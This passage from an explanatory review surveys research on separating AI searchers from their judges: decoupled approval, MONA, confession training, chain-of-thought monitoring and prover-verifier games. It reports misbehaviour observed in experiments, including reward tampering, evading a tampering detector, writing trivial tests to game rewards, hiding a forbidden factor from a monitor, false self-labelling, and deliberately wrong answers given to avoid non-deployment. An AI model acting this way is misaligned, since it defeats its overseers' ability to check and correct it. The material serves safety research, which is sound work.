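| Qwen2.5-7B, after fine-tuning on instructions | 39.4 | 42.4 | 31.6 | 31.8 |
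| Qwen3-8B | 36.8 | 39.3 | 39.8 | 39.6 |
| A Llama 3.1 model with extra reasoning training | 36.2 | 41.5 | 26.4 | 27.4 |

GPT-4o graded the instruction-following test, so those gains depend on another model's preferences. On the mathematics problems, which have answer keys, the single model was clearly ahead from only one of the four starting points. Training the original Llama 3.1 model this way was unstable, and its performance collapsed.

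The single model differed from the baseline in several ways besides its weights. Its judge kept learning during the run while the baseline's stayed frozen, and its searcher benefited from practice at ranking responses. The model also trained on mathematics and programming problems while learning to judge. Lu and colleagues compare a RewardBench score of 85.2 with the separate judge's 83.6, but the 85.2 comes from a run with those problems and no open-ended requests, so that model never scored its own answers for a reward. They suggest that a separate judge would benefit from the same reasoning data, which could close the gap without sharing weights.

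### Which kind of sharing does the damage

The incentive to give a blank answer comes from sharing a reward. The term λm̄(y) appears in the searcher's update whether the two roles share weights or not, and it disappears when the searcher's text and the judge's text each get their own reward. If a single response contains both the answer and the judgment, the reward formula must give an honest attempt a higher reward than a deliberate failure for every question.

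Sharing weights between the searcher and the judge has worked better than sharing a reward. Three groups trained one model in both roles and matched or beat their baselines on most measures, though all three gave each role its own reward and based the judge's on tests, answer keys or outside rankings. What one role learns about errors can help the other, but a badly rewarded judge can also harm the searcher through the shared weights. None of the three compared its model with a separate judge that had the same data and kept learning during the run, so their results don't show whether shared weights work better than separate ones. In V1, giving the judge the searcher's current answers also helped, once the system had excluded pairs with no correct program.

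A direct test of the loop would need only two training runs, with the same model and the same problems. The runs would differ only in whether the judge's accuracy counts towards the reward for the searcher's text. Researchers could then count the blank answers at each level of problem difficulty. If the derivation is right, blank answers should appear first on the hardest problems, and only in the run where the judge's accuracy counts towards the searcher's reward.

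## Giving each component its own reward, data and view

Developers can separate a searcher from a judge by scoring each on its own task, stopping later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps, training the two on different problems, or hiding some of the searcher's text from the judge. Each method removes one way to earn reward without doing the task, but none corrects a judge that accepts wrong answers.

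### What each separation removes

Rewarding the searcher only for its proof and the judge only for its verdict removes the incentive to give blank answers. But if the judge's score is the searcher's reward, the searcher still gains from any unsound proof the judge accepts.

In a system that works in steps, an early step can change what counts as success later. Suppose a model first writes a precise version of the claim that n² + n is always even, then proves what it wrote. If a successful proof also reinforces the wording of the claim, the model can learn to cover only the numbers from 1 to 10, which it can prove by working out ten cases. A developer can prevent this by rewarding the wording only for how well it matches the original claim. The model may still learn to fool whatever checks the match, and it gets no feedback on which accurate wordings lead to better proofs.

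A judge that trains on the searcher's problems can memorize their answers and give correct verdicts without checking the proofs. Its scores then look reliable until it is tested on new problems. Training the judge and searcher on different problems removes this shortcut, and some prover-verifier games do this. The judge can still learn from the searcher's current work, which helped in V1, if the searcher writes extra proofs for the judge's problems. Using different problems doesn't fix mistakes the judge makes on every problem, such as accepting a lone brace.

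If the judge reads the searcher's private reasoning and rejects proofs whose reasoning admits a gap, the searcher can raise its reward by leaving out the admission without fixing the gap. Showing the judge only the finished proof removes this incentive, but it also gives the judge less evidence, so it may accept the flawed proof.

### Decoupled approval

An early form of separation dealt with agents that tamper with their own feedback. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) considered agents that can influence every channel through which people tell them what to do. For example, an assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction ratings might change the user's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

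With decoupled approval, the agent samples two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other, called the query. The supervisor's approval reflects how good the query would be in the long run, and training uses it to adjust only the query's probability.

Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves an approval of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score. If the agent receives feedback on the action it just took, working earns 1 and pressing the button earns 10. With decoupled approval, an agent that presses the button 20% of the time adds an average of 2 points to the score for every query. Queries about working then average 3 and queries about the button average 2, so training favours working.

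The same result holds for any policy. Let δ(s, k) be the true approval of query k in situation s, and let c be the amount that tampering adds. The average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(k \mid s)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(k \mid s)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(k \mid s)\bigr]$$

The average of c can be factored out because the agent chose its action and its query independently. The last factor is zero because probabilities always sum to 1, so raising some means lowering others. Tampering therefore doesn't change the average update.

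This proof holds only if tampering changes the scores of all queries equally. If the button added its 10 points only to queries about the button, those queries would earn 2 on average and queries about working would earn 1, so training would again favour tampering.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback was ever wrong by more than 10.

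| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from training each action on the supervisor's approval, without later rewards. Agents trained this way tampered when they happened to pass the blocks, but didn't seek them out. Decoupling reduced tampering further, to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering. The two approval rows used policy gradients. With Q-learning, decoupling lowered the rate from 26% to 12%. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so these results don't show how well the method works with a supervisor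 who often misjudges actions.

The tampering detector caught every episode with tampering when the agent had not trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector's cutoff in 46% of episodes.

For a searcher that can run programs, decoupling would mean running one program and having the judge score another. If the first program altered the judge's stored scores, the higher score would go to the second program, so training would not reinforce the tampering. But decoupling can't stop an answer from fooling the judge through its own content, because the false score then goes to that same answer.

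### MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) used a similar idea to prevent hacks that take several steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The optimization is myopic because training adjusts each step only in response to that step's own reward. The approval is non-myopic because an overseer scores each step for how useful it is likely to be later.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action a_i in situation s_i with the highest value of

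$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

where r is the reward for one step, T is the last step, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The sum gives an action credit for everything that follows from it, including any errors it causes in later scores. MONA replaces that sum with the overseer's approval, r^A:

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward for the step. The overseer must base the approval on a prediction, not on what happened. The model can still learn multi-step plans, but mainly ones in which each step looks useful to the overseer.

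In the test-writing experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash reads a programming problem, writes ten tests for it, and then writes code. Its reward is mainly the fraction of its own tests that the code passes. A frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scores the tests for correctness and validity, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The reward for the tests has a tenth the weight of the reward for the code. Farquhar and colleagues used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds. The model could already solve most such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve its performance.

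Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code also reinforced the tests. Suppose ten varied, correct tests lead to code that passes eight of them, while ten copies of one easy test lead to code that passes all ten. Leaving aside the format and length terms, ordinary training gives the varied tests 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 and the copies 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. MONA gives each set 0.1, so the model gains nothing by writing copies or by writing varied tests, because the grader does not score coverage.

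After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model was clearly exploiting its own tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. A penalty for long code probably encouraged this, since returning the input takes fewer characters than sorting it. The model trained with MONA wrote a function that sorted the list.

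Ordinary training produced higher training rewards than MONA but lower scores on held-out tests, which the model had not written. Both models tried multi-step hacks during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them. MONA still allowed a one-step hack, in which the model could write code that checked for each test's input and returned the expected output.

### Hiding information from a monitor

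In Farquhar and colleagues' second experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the summary alone. A frozen monitor penalized any reference to nationality in the summary. In the artificial data, the correct decision was always to approve Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while cash flow indicated the correct decision only 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

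MONA reached roughly that limit. The model with ordinary training exceeded it with almost no penalty from the monitor, because it learned to describe English applicants in a more negative tone. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in an application, that model's performance fell sharply, while MONA's did not. The model with ordinary training was therefore using nationality, even though its summaries never mentioned it.

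The monitor's penalty may not have caused the concealment. Farquhar and colleagues once reversed its sign by mistake, which rewarded the model for referring to nationality, and ordinary training still produced a hidden signal. They think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training, and that the reward for the loan decision then strengthened a signal that fitted this habit.

They also tested MONA in a small grid world, where an agent should push one box into a hole but can get more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. MONA training removed this behaviour even from an agent that had previously done it every time, so the protection can't depend only on the agent failing to discover the hack.

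### When approval depends on later results

In the loan experiment, MONA stopped working when the approval reward depended on a later decision. A frozen model read the summary and made the loan decision, and the summary's reward depended on whether that decision was correct according to the biased data. The model in training learned to steer the frozen model through the summary's tone, so nationality again influenced the decisions.

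A search pipeline could have the same problem if the checker earned reward whenever a frozen judge accepted the searcher's revised proof. The checker could learn to recommend changes that get the proof accepted without fixing it. Xi and colleagues' critic had no such incentive because revisions were checked against true answers.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to construct the approval. One of the safest is for an overseer to predict whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. Letting the overseer assume that the agent will continue the task allows more strategies but is still fairly safe. At the other extreme, the overseer could let the agent finish the task and use its final reward as the approval, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a preprint that reproduces and extends the grid-world experiment,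 calls the effect of this choice on MONA's safety a critical open question.

The approval also determines how much performance MONA loses. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best strategy if the approval equals the true future value of each action under that strategy. If the approval instead reflects the future value of each action under an expert's strategy, MONA does at least as well as the expert. But a real overseer may reject a good action that looks like a mistake. For example, AlphaGo's Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol surprised top players, so it would have been difficult to learn with MONA.

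In the language-model experiments, models trained with MONA earned less training reward because they gave up hacks, and they wrote better code on the programming problems. Those results don't measure how much performance MONA loses on tasks where an unexpected plan is a good one. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

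### Confessions

A developer can also give separate rewards to two pieces of text from the same model. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a model that writes an ordinary answer and then, when a system message asks for one, a confession about that answer. The confession lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and reports any uncertainties or difficult judgments.

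A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. That score affects only the confession, not the reward for the answer. If the model cheats on a programming test and admits it, it keeps any reward it got by cheating and also gets a reward for the admission.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this might produce honest reports even when the judge is easy to fool. In its example, an honest solution to a hard programming problem has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a hack has a 50% chance of fooling the scorer, so training favours the hack. Suppose that a model that has cheated could also fool the confession judge half the time by denying it. Admitting it still gets more reward if the judge accepts a true admission more than half the time. The judge should often be able to do this, because the model can show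 exactly how it cheated and the judge has only one claim to check.

The argument depends on keeping the rewards separate. Suppose the judge accepts true admissions 90% of the time. If an admission also cancelled the reward for the program, cheating and admitting it would earn 0.9 on average. Cheating and denying it would earn 1.0, with 0.5 from the program and 0.5 from the denial, so the model would earn 0.1 more by denying. With separate rewards, the program earns an average of 0.5 in both cases, while the confession earns 0.9 if it admits the cheating and 0.5 if it denies it.

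The searcher in DeepSeekMath-V2 loses reward by reporting an error that the judge missed. A model that confesses, by contrast, can earn reward for giving the judge new evidence, even if its original answer fooled the grader that scored it.

### What the confession experiments found

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This rate depends on both how often the model misbehaves and how often it then fails to confess. If the model broke its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

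Another experiment used the same weak judge to grade both the answer and the confession. The tasks required sentences of specific lengths, such as 12 words and then 18, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words. As training continued, the judge became less accurate at detecting these failures in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate. By the end, the model confessed to nearly 100% of its failures.

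This result suggests that a judge can be too weak to score an answer but good enough to score a confession about it. Counting every sentence in a long letter is difficult for the judge, but a confession can identify which sentence to count. The result may not extend to errors that are hard to verify even when pointed out.

According to OpenAI, nearly all missed confessions came from confusion. Either the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Separate rewards can't solve this problem, because a model can't report an error it doesn't know about.

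Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a slightly improved version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but made it more likely to state, when it had misbehaved, that it had failed an objective because of the bad behaviour. Results got worse on one test, in which the model had been told that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, and deliberately gave wrong answers. In most of the missed cases the researchers inspected, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it was trying to stay below the limit.

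An independent reproduction with the much smaller Qwen3-8B found a similar pattern in a more limited setting. The model had to write five sentences of alternating lengths, and a 4-billion-parameter model judged them. At every checkpoint over 100 training steps, at most 10% of the evaluated paragraphs met all the word counts. The model usually still labelled its sentences with the requested lengths, but its confessions became more accurate.

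The prompt in the reproduction asked the model to write a word count after each sentence, so the model had not discovered the false labels by itself. The experiment supports the idea that honest confessions can develop alongside bad answers. It doesn't test whether a weak judge can train them, because a program scored the confessions by counting the words.

Further tests supported OpenAI's explanation that confusion causes most failures. In models without confession training, a prompt to number every word before confessing removed most incorrect confessions. In the trained model, prompts that pressured it to appear successful did little harm, but an explicit instruction to always claim full compliance reduced honest confessions of failure to about 3%.

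### Can the model fool the confession judge?

Barak and colleagues' argument requires only that their confession judge be more likely to accept a true admission than a false denial, and they don't claim that the judge is impossible to fool. The requirement is most likely to hold when the cheating is deliberate and easy to demonstrate. With a subtle gap in a proof, the judge might accept a denial 95% of the time but correctly interpret an accurate explanation of the gap only 80% of the time. The model would then get more reward on average by denying the gap.

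One reader of the post by Barak and colleagues raised a similar objection. If a model does something wrong that people would struggle to notice, its claim that everything is fine is as hard to verify as the original work. The model could learn to confess only what a person would have noticed, or to present a minor fault as the worst one. A second reader replied that training often strengthens tendencies a model already has, so an existing tendency to report honestly might survive some mistakes by the judge. A third answered that such a judge errs in a consistent direction, because it always rewards reports of what people would notice but sometimes penalizes reports of what actually happened.

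The word-count experiment can't settle this disagreement, because its judge could verify an admission fairly easily. A better test would use errors that the confession judge often fails to recognize even when the model explains them, and would measure the model's honesty using experts or an answer key. Until someone runs that test, the evidence for confessions is strongest where misconduct is easy to prove once the model admits it.

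Even accurate confessions don't prevent misconduct. OpenAI presents them mainly as a tool for monitoring and diagnosis. If a developer used them to reduce the reward for the main answer, the model would again lose reward by admitting a fault. The fixed format also limits what confessions reveal, since a model may answer the questions honestly without mentioning a problem they don't cover.

### Keeping reasoning text out of the reward

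A model's chain of thought may reveal problems that a confession leaves out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that the chain of thought may contain information that training discourages in the final output, such as an intention to misbehave. A monitor can use this information to flag or block a harmful action, but the chain of thought becomes less useful for monitoring if training teaches the model to hide it.

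On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for making reinforcement learning safer. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, they call for hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, to prevent models from evading monitoring of that reasoning. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of a model inside or outside the company.

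Suppose a searcher writes four proofs with the same gap, and the judge would accept all four from the proofs alone. In its private reasoning for one of them, the searcher writes that it couldn't prove the step and hopes the judge won't notice. If the judge reads only the proofs, each gets a reward of 1, so every GRPO advantage is zero and training changes nothing. If the judge also reads the reasoning, it rejects the proof with the admission. That response gets an advantage of −1.73, and the other three get about +0.58 each. Training then makes the admission less likely and reinforces three proofs with the same gap.

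Hiding the reasoning gives up a chance to catch that gap during training, but developers can still find admissions when they monitor the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives a similar reason for valuing this text: a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. A monitor can read the reasoning without directly encouraging the model to hide it, as long as the monitor's findings don't affect the reward.

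The reward for the answer can still change the reasoning indirectly. Developers usually update the model on its reasoning and its answer together, so any style of reasoning that leads to better scores becomes more common. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at current scales doesn't appear to make models meaningfully harder to monitor overall. But on tasks that the models could complete with less reasoning, their chains of thought became shorter and harder to monitor during training.

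Separating the grader from the reasoning is also easy to get wrong. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses training runs for recent OpenAI models in which automated graders accidentally received the chain of thought. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. Developers still need to check what each grader actually received.

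## Training a checker against a searcher that tries to fool it

Giving each part its own reward, data and view doesn't correct the checker's mistakes. A developer can look for those mistakes by rewarding a searcher for wrong answers that the checker accepts, and then train the checker to reject those answers. Prover-verifier games use this method, aiming for a checker that is hard to fool and a searcher whose correct answers are easy to check.

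### Completeness and soundness

The game comes from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a computer with limited power gets help from a far more powerful one that it can't trust. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned this theory into a way of training neural networks. The checker is trained to answer a yes-or-no question correctly. The searcher sends it a message and is trained to make it as confident as possible that the answer is yes, whether or not that is correct. Their goals therefore conflict only when the correct answer is no.

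Suppose the question is whether 91 is composite, meaning the product of two smaller whole numbers. A checker that can multiply but can't find factors may be unable to answer alone. If the searcher sends 7 and 13, the checker can multiply them and answer yes. For 97, which is prime, no pair of smaller whole numbers would pass the same test.

This checker has the two properties that the game is meant to produce:

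- Completeness: some searcher can always convince the checker to answer yes when yes is correct.
- Soundness: no searcher can convince the checker to answer yes when the correct answer is no.

A checker that always answers yes is complete but not sound, and one that always answers no is sound but not complete. Soundness is much stricter than a low false-accept rate on a test set because it covers every message a searcher could send, including a single brace character.

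Let x be the question, y the correct answer (1 for yes and 0 for no), z the searcher's message, and p the probability that the checker gives to an answer. The checker and the searcher each try to minimize an average loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{checker}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log p(y \mid x, z)\bigr], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{searcher}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log p(1 \mid x, z)\bigr]$$

The formulas differ only in that the checker's has the correct answer where the searcher's always has yes.

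### Why the checker should commit first

These losses don't guarantee a useful result, because the outcome also depends on who commits to a strategy first. A strategy is a complete rule for handling any question, which in a neural network means its weights. Anil and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the correct answer is yes half the time and the checker sees only the searcher's message. The searcher can report the correct answer or send a blank, but it can't report the wrong answer, just as it couldn't send factors of a prime.

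To keep the losses finite, suppose the checker's probability of answering yes must stay between 1% and 99%. If the searcher commits to reporting the answer, the checker learns to answer yes 99% of the time after "yes" and 1% of the time after "no". The searcher's loss is then 0.01 for half the questions and 4.61 for the other half, or 2.31 on average. If the searcher commits to sending blanks, the checker can only guess and the searcher's loss is 0.69, so sending blanks is the better strategy for the searcher.

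Now suppose the checker first commits to answering yes 99% of the time after "yes" and 1% of the time after anything else. The searcher's loss is still 2.31 if it reports the answer, but is now 4.61 if it sends blanks.

| Who commits first | Searcher's loss for reporting the answer | Searcher's loss for sending blanks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | 2.31 | 0.69 | The searcher sends blanks and the checker guesses |
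| Checker | 2.31 | 4.61 | The searcher reports the answer and the checker is right 99% of the time |

If the searcher commits to a strategy first, the checker will respond optimally to whatever it sends, so the searcher does better by sending nothing useful. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people can't tell what is true. The logarithm in the searcher's loss strengthens the effect because it heavily penalizes a confident no. If the loss were the checker's chance of answering no, both strategies would give the searcher a loss of 0.5, so neither would be better.

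If the searcher and checker choose their strategies at the same time, they can settle on the good strategies or get stuck with bad ones. Suppose the searcher sends only blanks and the checker ignores every message and guesses. The checker learns nothing from the searcher, but this is still a Nash equilibrium because neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Reading blank messages wouldn't help the checker, and reporting answers wouldn't help the searcher while the checker ignores them.

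Whether the checker chooses its rule before or after seeing the question also matters. If it chooses afterward, it can pick "always yes" when yes is correct and "always no" otherwise. That rule gets the question right without checking anything and is useless for the next one.

Anil and colleagues compared eight orders in which the searcher commits, the checker commits and the question appears. Reaching an equilibrium guarantees a complete and sound checker in only two of them. In both, the checker commits before the searcher does and before the question appears. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader chooses its strategy knowing that a follower will respond as well as it can. When the checker leads, its strategy must account for a searcher that will find any wrong answer the checker would accept. If a complete and sound rule is available, the checker chooses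 it, because that rule has zero loss and any incomplete or unsound rule has more.

### Testing the checker after freezing it

Calculating how a follower would respond to every possible strategy takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues updated the two networks in turn and tested the result. In one task, the checker has to determine whether the single plus sign in a picture is blue. The checker can look at only part of the picture, so it depends on the searcher's message to locate the plus sign.

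They then froze the checker and tried to fool it, by training the searcher further and by directly optimizing its messages. The checker from the game rejected every false claim from the retrained searcher and almost every one from the optimized messages. When there was no blue plus, the searcher sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, and the checker looked there and rejected it. A comparison checker, trained with a searcher that always argued for the correct answer, rejected none of the false claims.

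Accuracy during training would not have shown the weakness. A cooperative searcher may reveal the answer through a feature of its messages unrelated to the evidence, which Anil and colleagues call a "tell". A checker that relies on the tell looks accurate until a searcher uses the tell to support a false claim. The tests support the game's basic idea, but the networks and tasks were tiny, and the figures for the plus-sign task come from the best of four runs.

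### Helpful and sneaky searchers

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapted the game to language models that write solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. The aim was to make the solutions legible, meaning clear and easy to check. The checker reads a solution and gives it a score v between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be correct. One model plays two searchers under different prompts. The helpful searcher tries to write a correct solution that the checker accepts, and the sneaky searcher tries to write a wrong one that the checker accepts.

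Let c be 1 if a solution's final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and use the subscripts h and s for helpful and sneaky solutions. The checker's utility, which it tries to maximize, is

$$R_{\text{checker}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\ell(v_h, c_h) + \ell(v_s, c_s)\bigr]$$

where the loss ℓ is zero only when the score equals the truth. The searcher's utility is

$$R_{\text{searcher}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[r(v_h, c_h) + r(v_s, 1 - c_s)\bigr]$$

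The second input to the reward r is 1 when the solution fits the searcher's role, so it is c for the helpful searcher and 1 − c for the sneaky one. A solution that fits the role must always earn more than one that doesn't, whatever the checker's scores. Among solutions that fit, a higher score must earn more.

One reward that meets both conditions is 1 + v for a solution that fits the role and 0 for one that doesn't. In a problem from the experiments, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the correct answer is 45. The scores in this table are invented.

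| Role | Solution | Checker's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Reaches 45 with clear steps | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Helpful | Reaches 45 with confusing steps | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Helpful | Reaches 36 convincingly | 0.9 | 0 |
| Sneaky | Reaches 36 with an obvious mistake | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Sneaky | Reaches 36 convincingly | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Sneaky | Reaches 45 with clear steps | 0.9 | 0 |

The helpful searcher gains nothing by fooling the checker, because a wrong answer gets a reward of 0 however convincing it is. The sneaky searcher produces the convincing wrong answers that the checker needs to learn from.

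### The theorem and its assumptions

Kirchner and colleagues prove that, when the checker commits first, the game is at equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness both hold. Their definition of completeness is stricter than Anil and colleagues' definition. It requires the helpful searcher to solve every problem correctly and the checker to accept all of its solutions. Soundness means that the checker gives a score of 0 to any wrong solution that a searcher of the same kind could write.

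The argument for soundness works by contradiction. Suppose the checker makes no mistakes on the solutions it receives at equilibrium, but would give some other wrong solution a score above 0. The sneaky searcher could then get a higher reward by submitting that solution, so this was not an equilibrium. The helpful searcher must likewise be correct, since replacing any wrong solution with a correct one would raise its reward.

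The theorem assumes that the searcher can use any deterministic rule for turning problems into solutions, and that every problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution. The proof also relies on the checker reaching zero loss at equilibrium. Real language models don't meet these conditions, because they sample their words from a probability distribution and can't represent every possible rule. A small checker may also be unable to recognize every correct solution. Even if an equilibrium exists, training isn't guaranteed to find it, so Kirchner and colleagues aimed for an approximate one.

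*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that such assumptions matter. In Anil and colleagues' version, the searcher must send one fixed message for each question and the checker must choose from a restricted set of rules. Hammond and Adam-Day construct a problem where, without those limits, an equilibrium may be unsound and a sound checker may not be part of any equilibrium. They also point out that most machine learning minimizes average loss, while safety may require low loss in the worst case, because a searcher can learn to exploit even a rare mistake.

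### The training loop of 2024

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, with a searcher that had about a thousand times as much pretraining compute as the main checker. They split the problems into two equal halves, one for training the checker and one for training the searcher, so the two never trained on the same problem. Each round worked as follows:

1. The checker starts from its original weights and learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. In the opening round, the solutions come from the untrained searcher. Later rounds mix in solutions from the searchers of all previous rounds, with equal numbers of correct and wrong ones.
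2. The checker is now frozen. The searcher starts from its original weights and trains on its own half of the problems, with a randomly assigned role for each attempt.
3. The round usually ends when the sneaky searcher's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful searcher's correct ones. The new solutions join the checker's training data, and the next round begins.

Freezing the checker during the second step approximates a game in which the checker commits first. Both models return to their original weights each round, so only the checker's data carries over. The older solutions in that data matter because a checker trained only on the latest tricks would have no training on earlier ones.

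The checker learned from pairs of solutions to the same problem. If V is its score, z⁺ is the correct solution and z⁻ is the wrong one, the main part of its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(V(x, z^+) - V(x, z^-)\bigr)$$

where σ converts the difference into a probability. If the correct solution scores 2 points more than the wrong one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points less, the loss is 2.13.

The most effective reward for the searcher did not meet the theorem's conditions. Kirchner and colleagues compared the checker's score for each solution with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role. A solution at or below the average received −1. A solution above the average received its margin over the average if it fitted the role, and the negative of that margin if it didn't. A helpful searcher could therefore get −1 for a correct solution that the checker scored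 poorly and −0.3 for a wrong one that scored slightly above average, whereas the theorem requires the correct solution to earn more in every case.

A reward closer to the theorem did worse. It gave a fixed penalty to any solution that didn't fit the searcher's role, and otherwise equaled the checker's score. With this reward, the checker did not become steadily harder to fool over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues think the helpful and sneaky searchers quickly developed different styles, so the checker could learn to recognize the style instead of the mistake. A very small model they trained to predict which role had written a solution could still do so easily in later rounds. With the more successful reward, its accuracy was close to chance by the last round.

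### Did the checker become harder to fool?

To test the checkers, Kirchner and colleagues froze them and trained new searchers only in the sneaky role. These attackers generally needed more training to succeed against checkers from later rounds. After the first round, none of the three kinds of attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a checker with a hundredth of the searcher's compute. A checker with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until round 4. This is good evidence that the checkers grew more resistant to attacks like those used in training, but Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their tests were far from complete.

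Training was unstable and produced poor solutions when the checker had a ten-thousandth of the searcher's compute. With a checker as large as the searcher, later rounds of training didn't make the checker harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this is because a sneaky searcher can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model, though they couldn't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

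The sneaky solutions also changed. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), includes two wrong solutions to the problem about Shawna's father. In the round 1 solution, the searcher correctly finds that Shawna is 9, then multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36. In the round 3 solution, it multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 and gets 15 for Shawna's age, then correctly multiplies 15 by 5 to get 75. A checker that only tested the arithmetic would catch the round 1 mistake but miss the round 3 one. Across many problems, GPT-4 judged a growing share of each sneaky solution to be valid, although it still usually found one clearly invalid part.

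### What people could check

The small checker was partly a stand-in for human readers, so Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people also found the solutions easier to judge. They showed 75 people a balanced mix of correct and wrong solutions and gave them up to 45 seconds to judge each one, without a calculator or scratch paper. After removing four people whose answers were no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgments.

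Training a searcher only for correct answers made its solutions much harder to judge. It began solving each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answers were right. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimized ones. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful searcher's solutions over successive rounds of the game. By the end, they could judge its solutions as well as the original model's, and many more of its answers were correct.

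The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker. People became worse at spotting their flaws in later rounds, but this result comes from an earlier pilot with only ten people. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the trend.

The more legible solutions were less accurate. The searcher trained only for correctness solved about 80% of the problems, and the helpful searcher solved about 60%. OpenAI says the helpful searcher improved half as much as the one trained only for correctness, which implies that the original model solved about 40%. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax".

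Part of the loss may come from the setup. The helpful and sneaky searchers shared weights, and the helpful searcher's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the same model was also learning to give wrong answers. The model also had to work out the answer in the same text that the checker had to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggested training one model to find answers and another to explain them, which might remove some or all of the loss.

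### The decoupled game of 2026

Kim and Lee (2026) tried this division of work in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver only to get correct answers, then froze it. A translator rewrote the solver's solution into a form that was easier to check. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's final answer, and in its sneaky role, it had to argue for a wrong one. They gave the sneaky translator the correct answer so that it could avoid giving that answer.

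They also separate two requirements that Kirchner and colleagues had combined in the word "completeness":

- Correctness: the system's answer is always right.
- Completeness: the checker accepts the system's solution whenever its answer is right.

This lets a system count as complete even if it gets some problems wrong, which is more realistic. Soundness still means that the checker rejects every solution with a wrong answer.

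Let f be 1 if the faithful translator's answer matches the solver's and 0 if it doesn't. With the subscripts f and s for the faithful and sneaky translations, the translator's utility is

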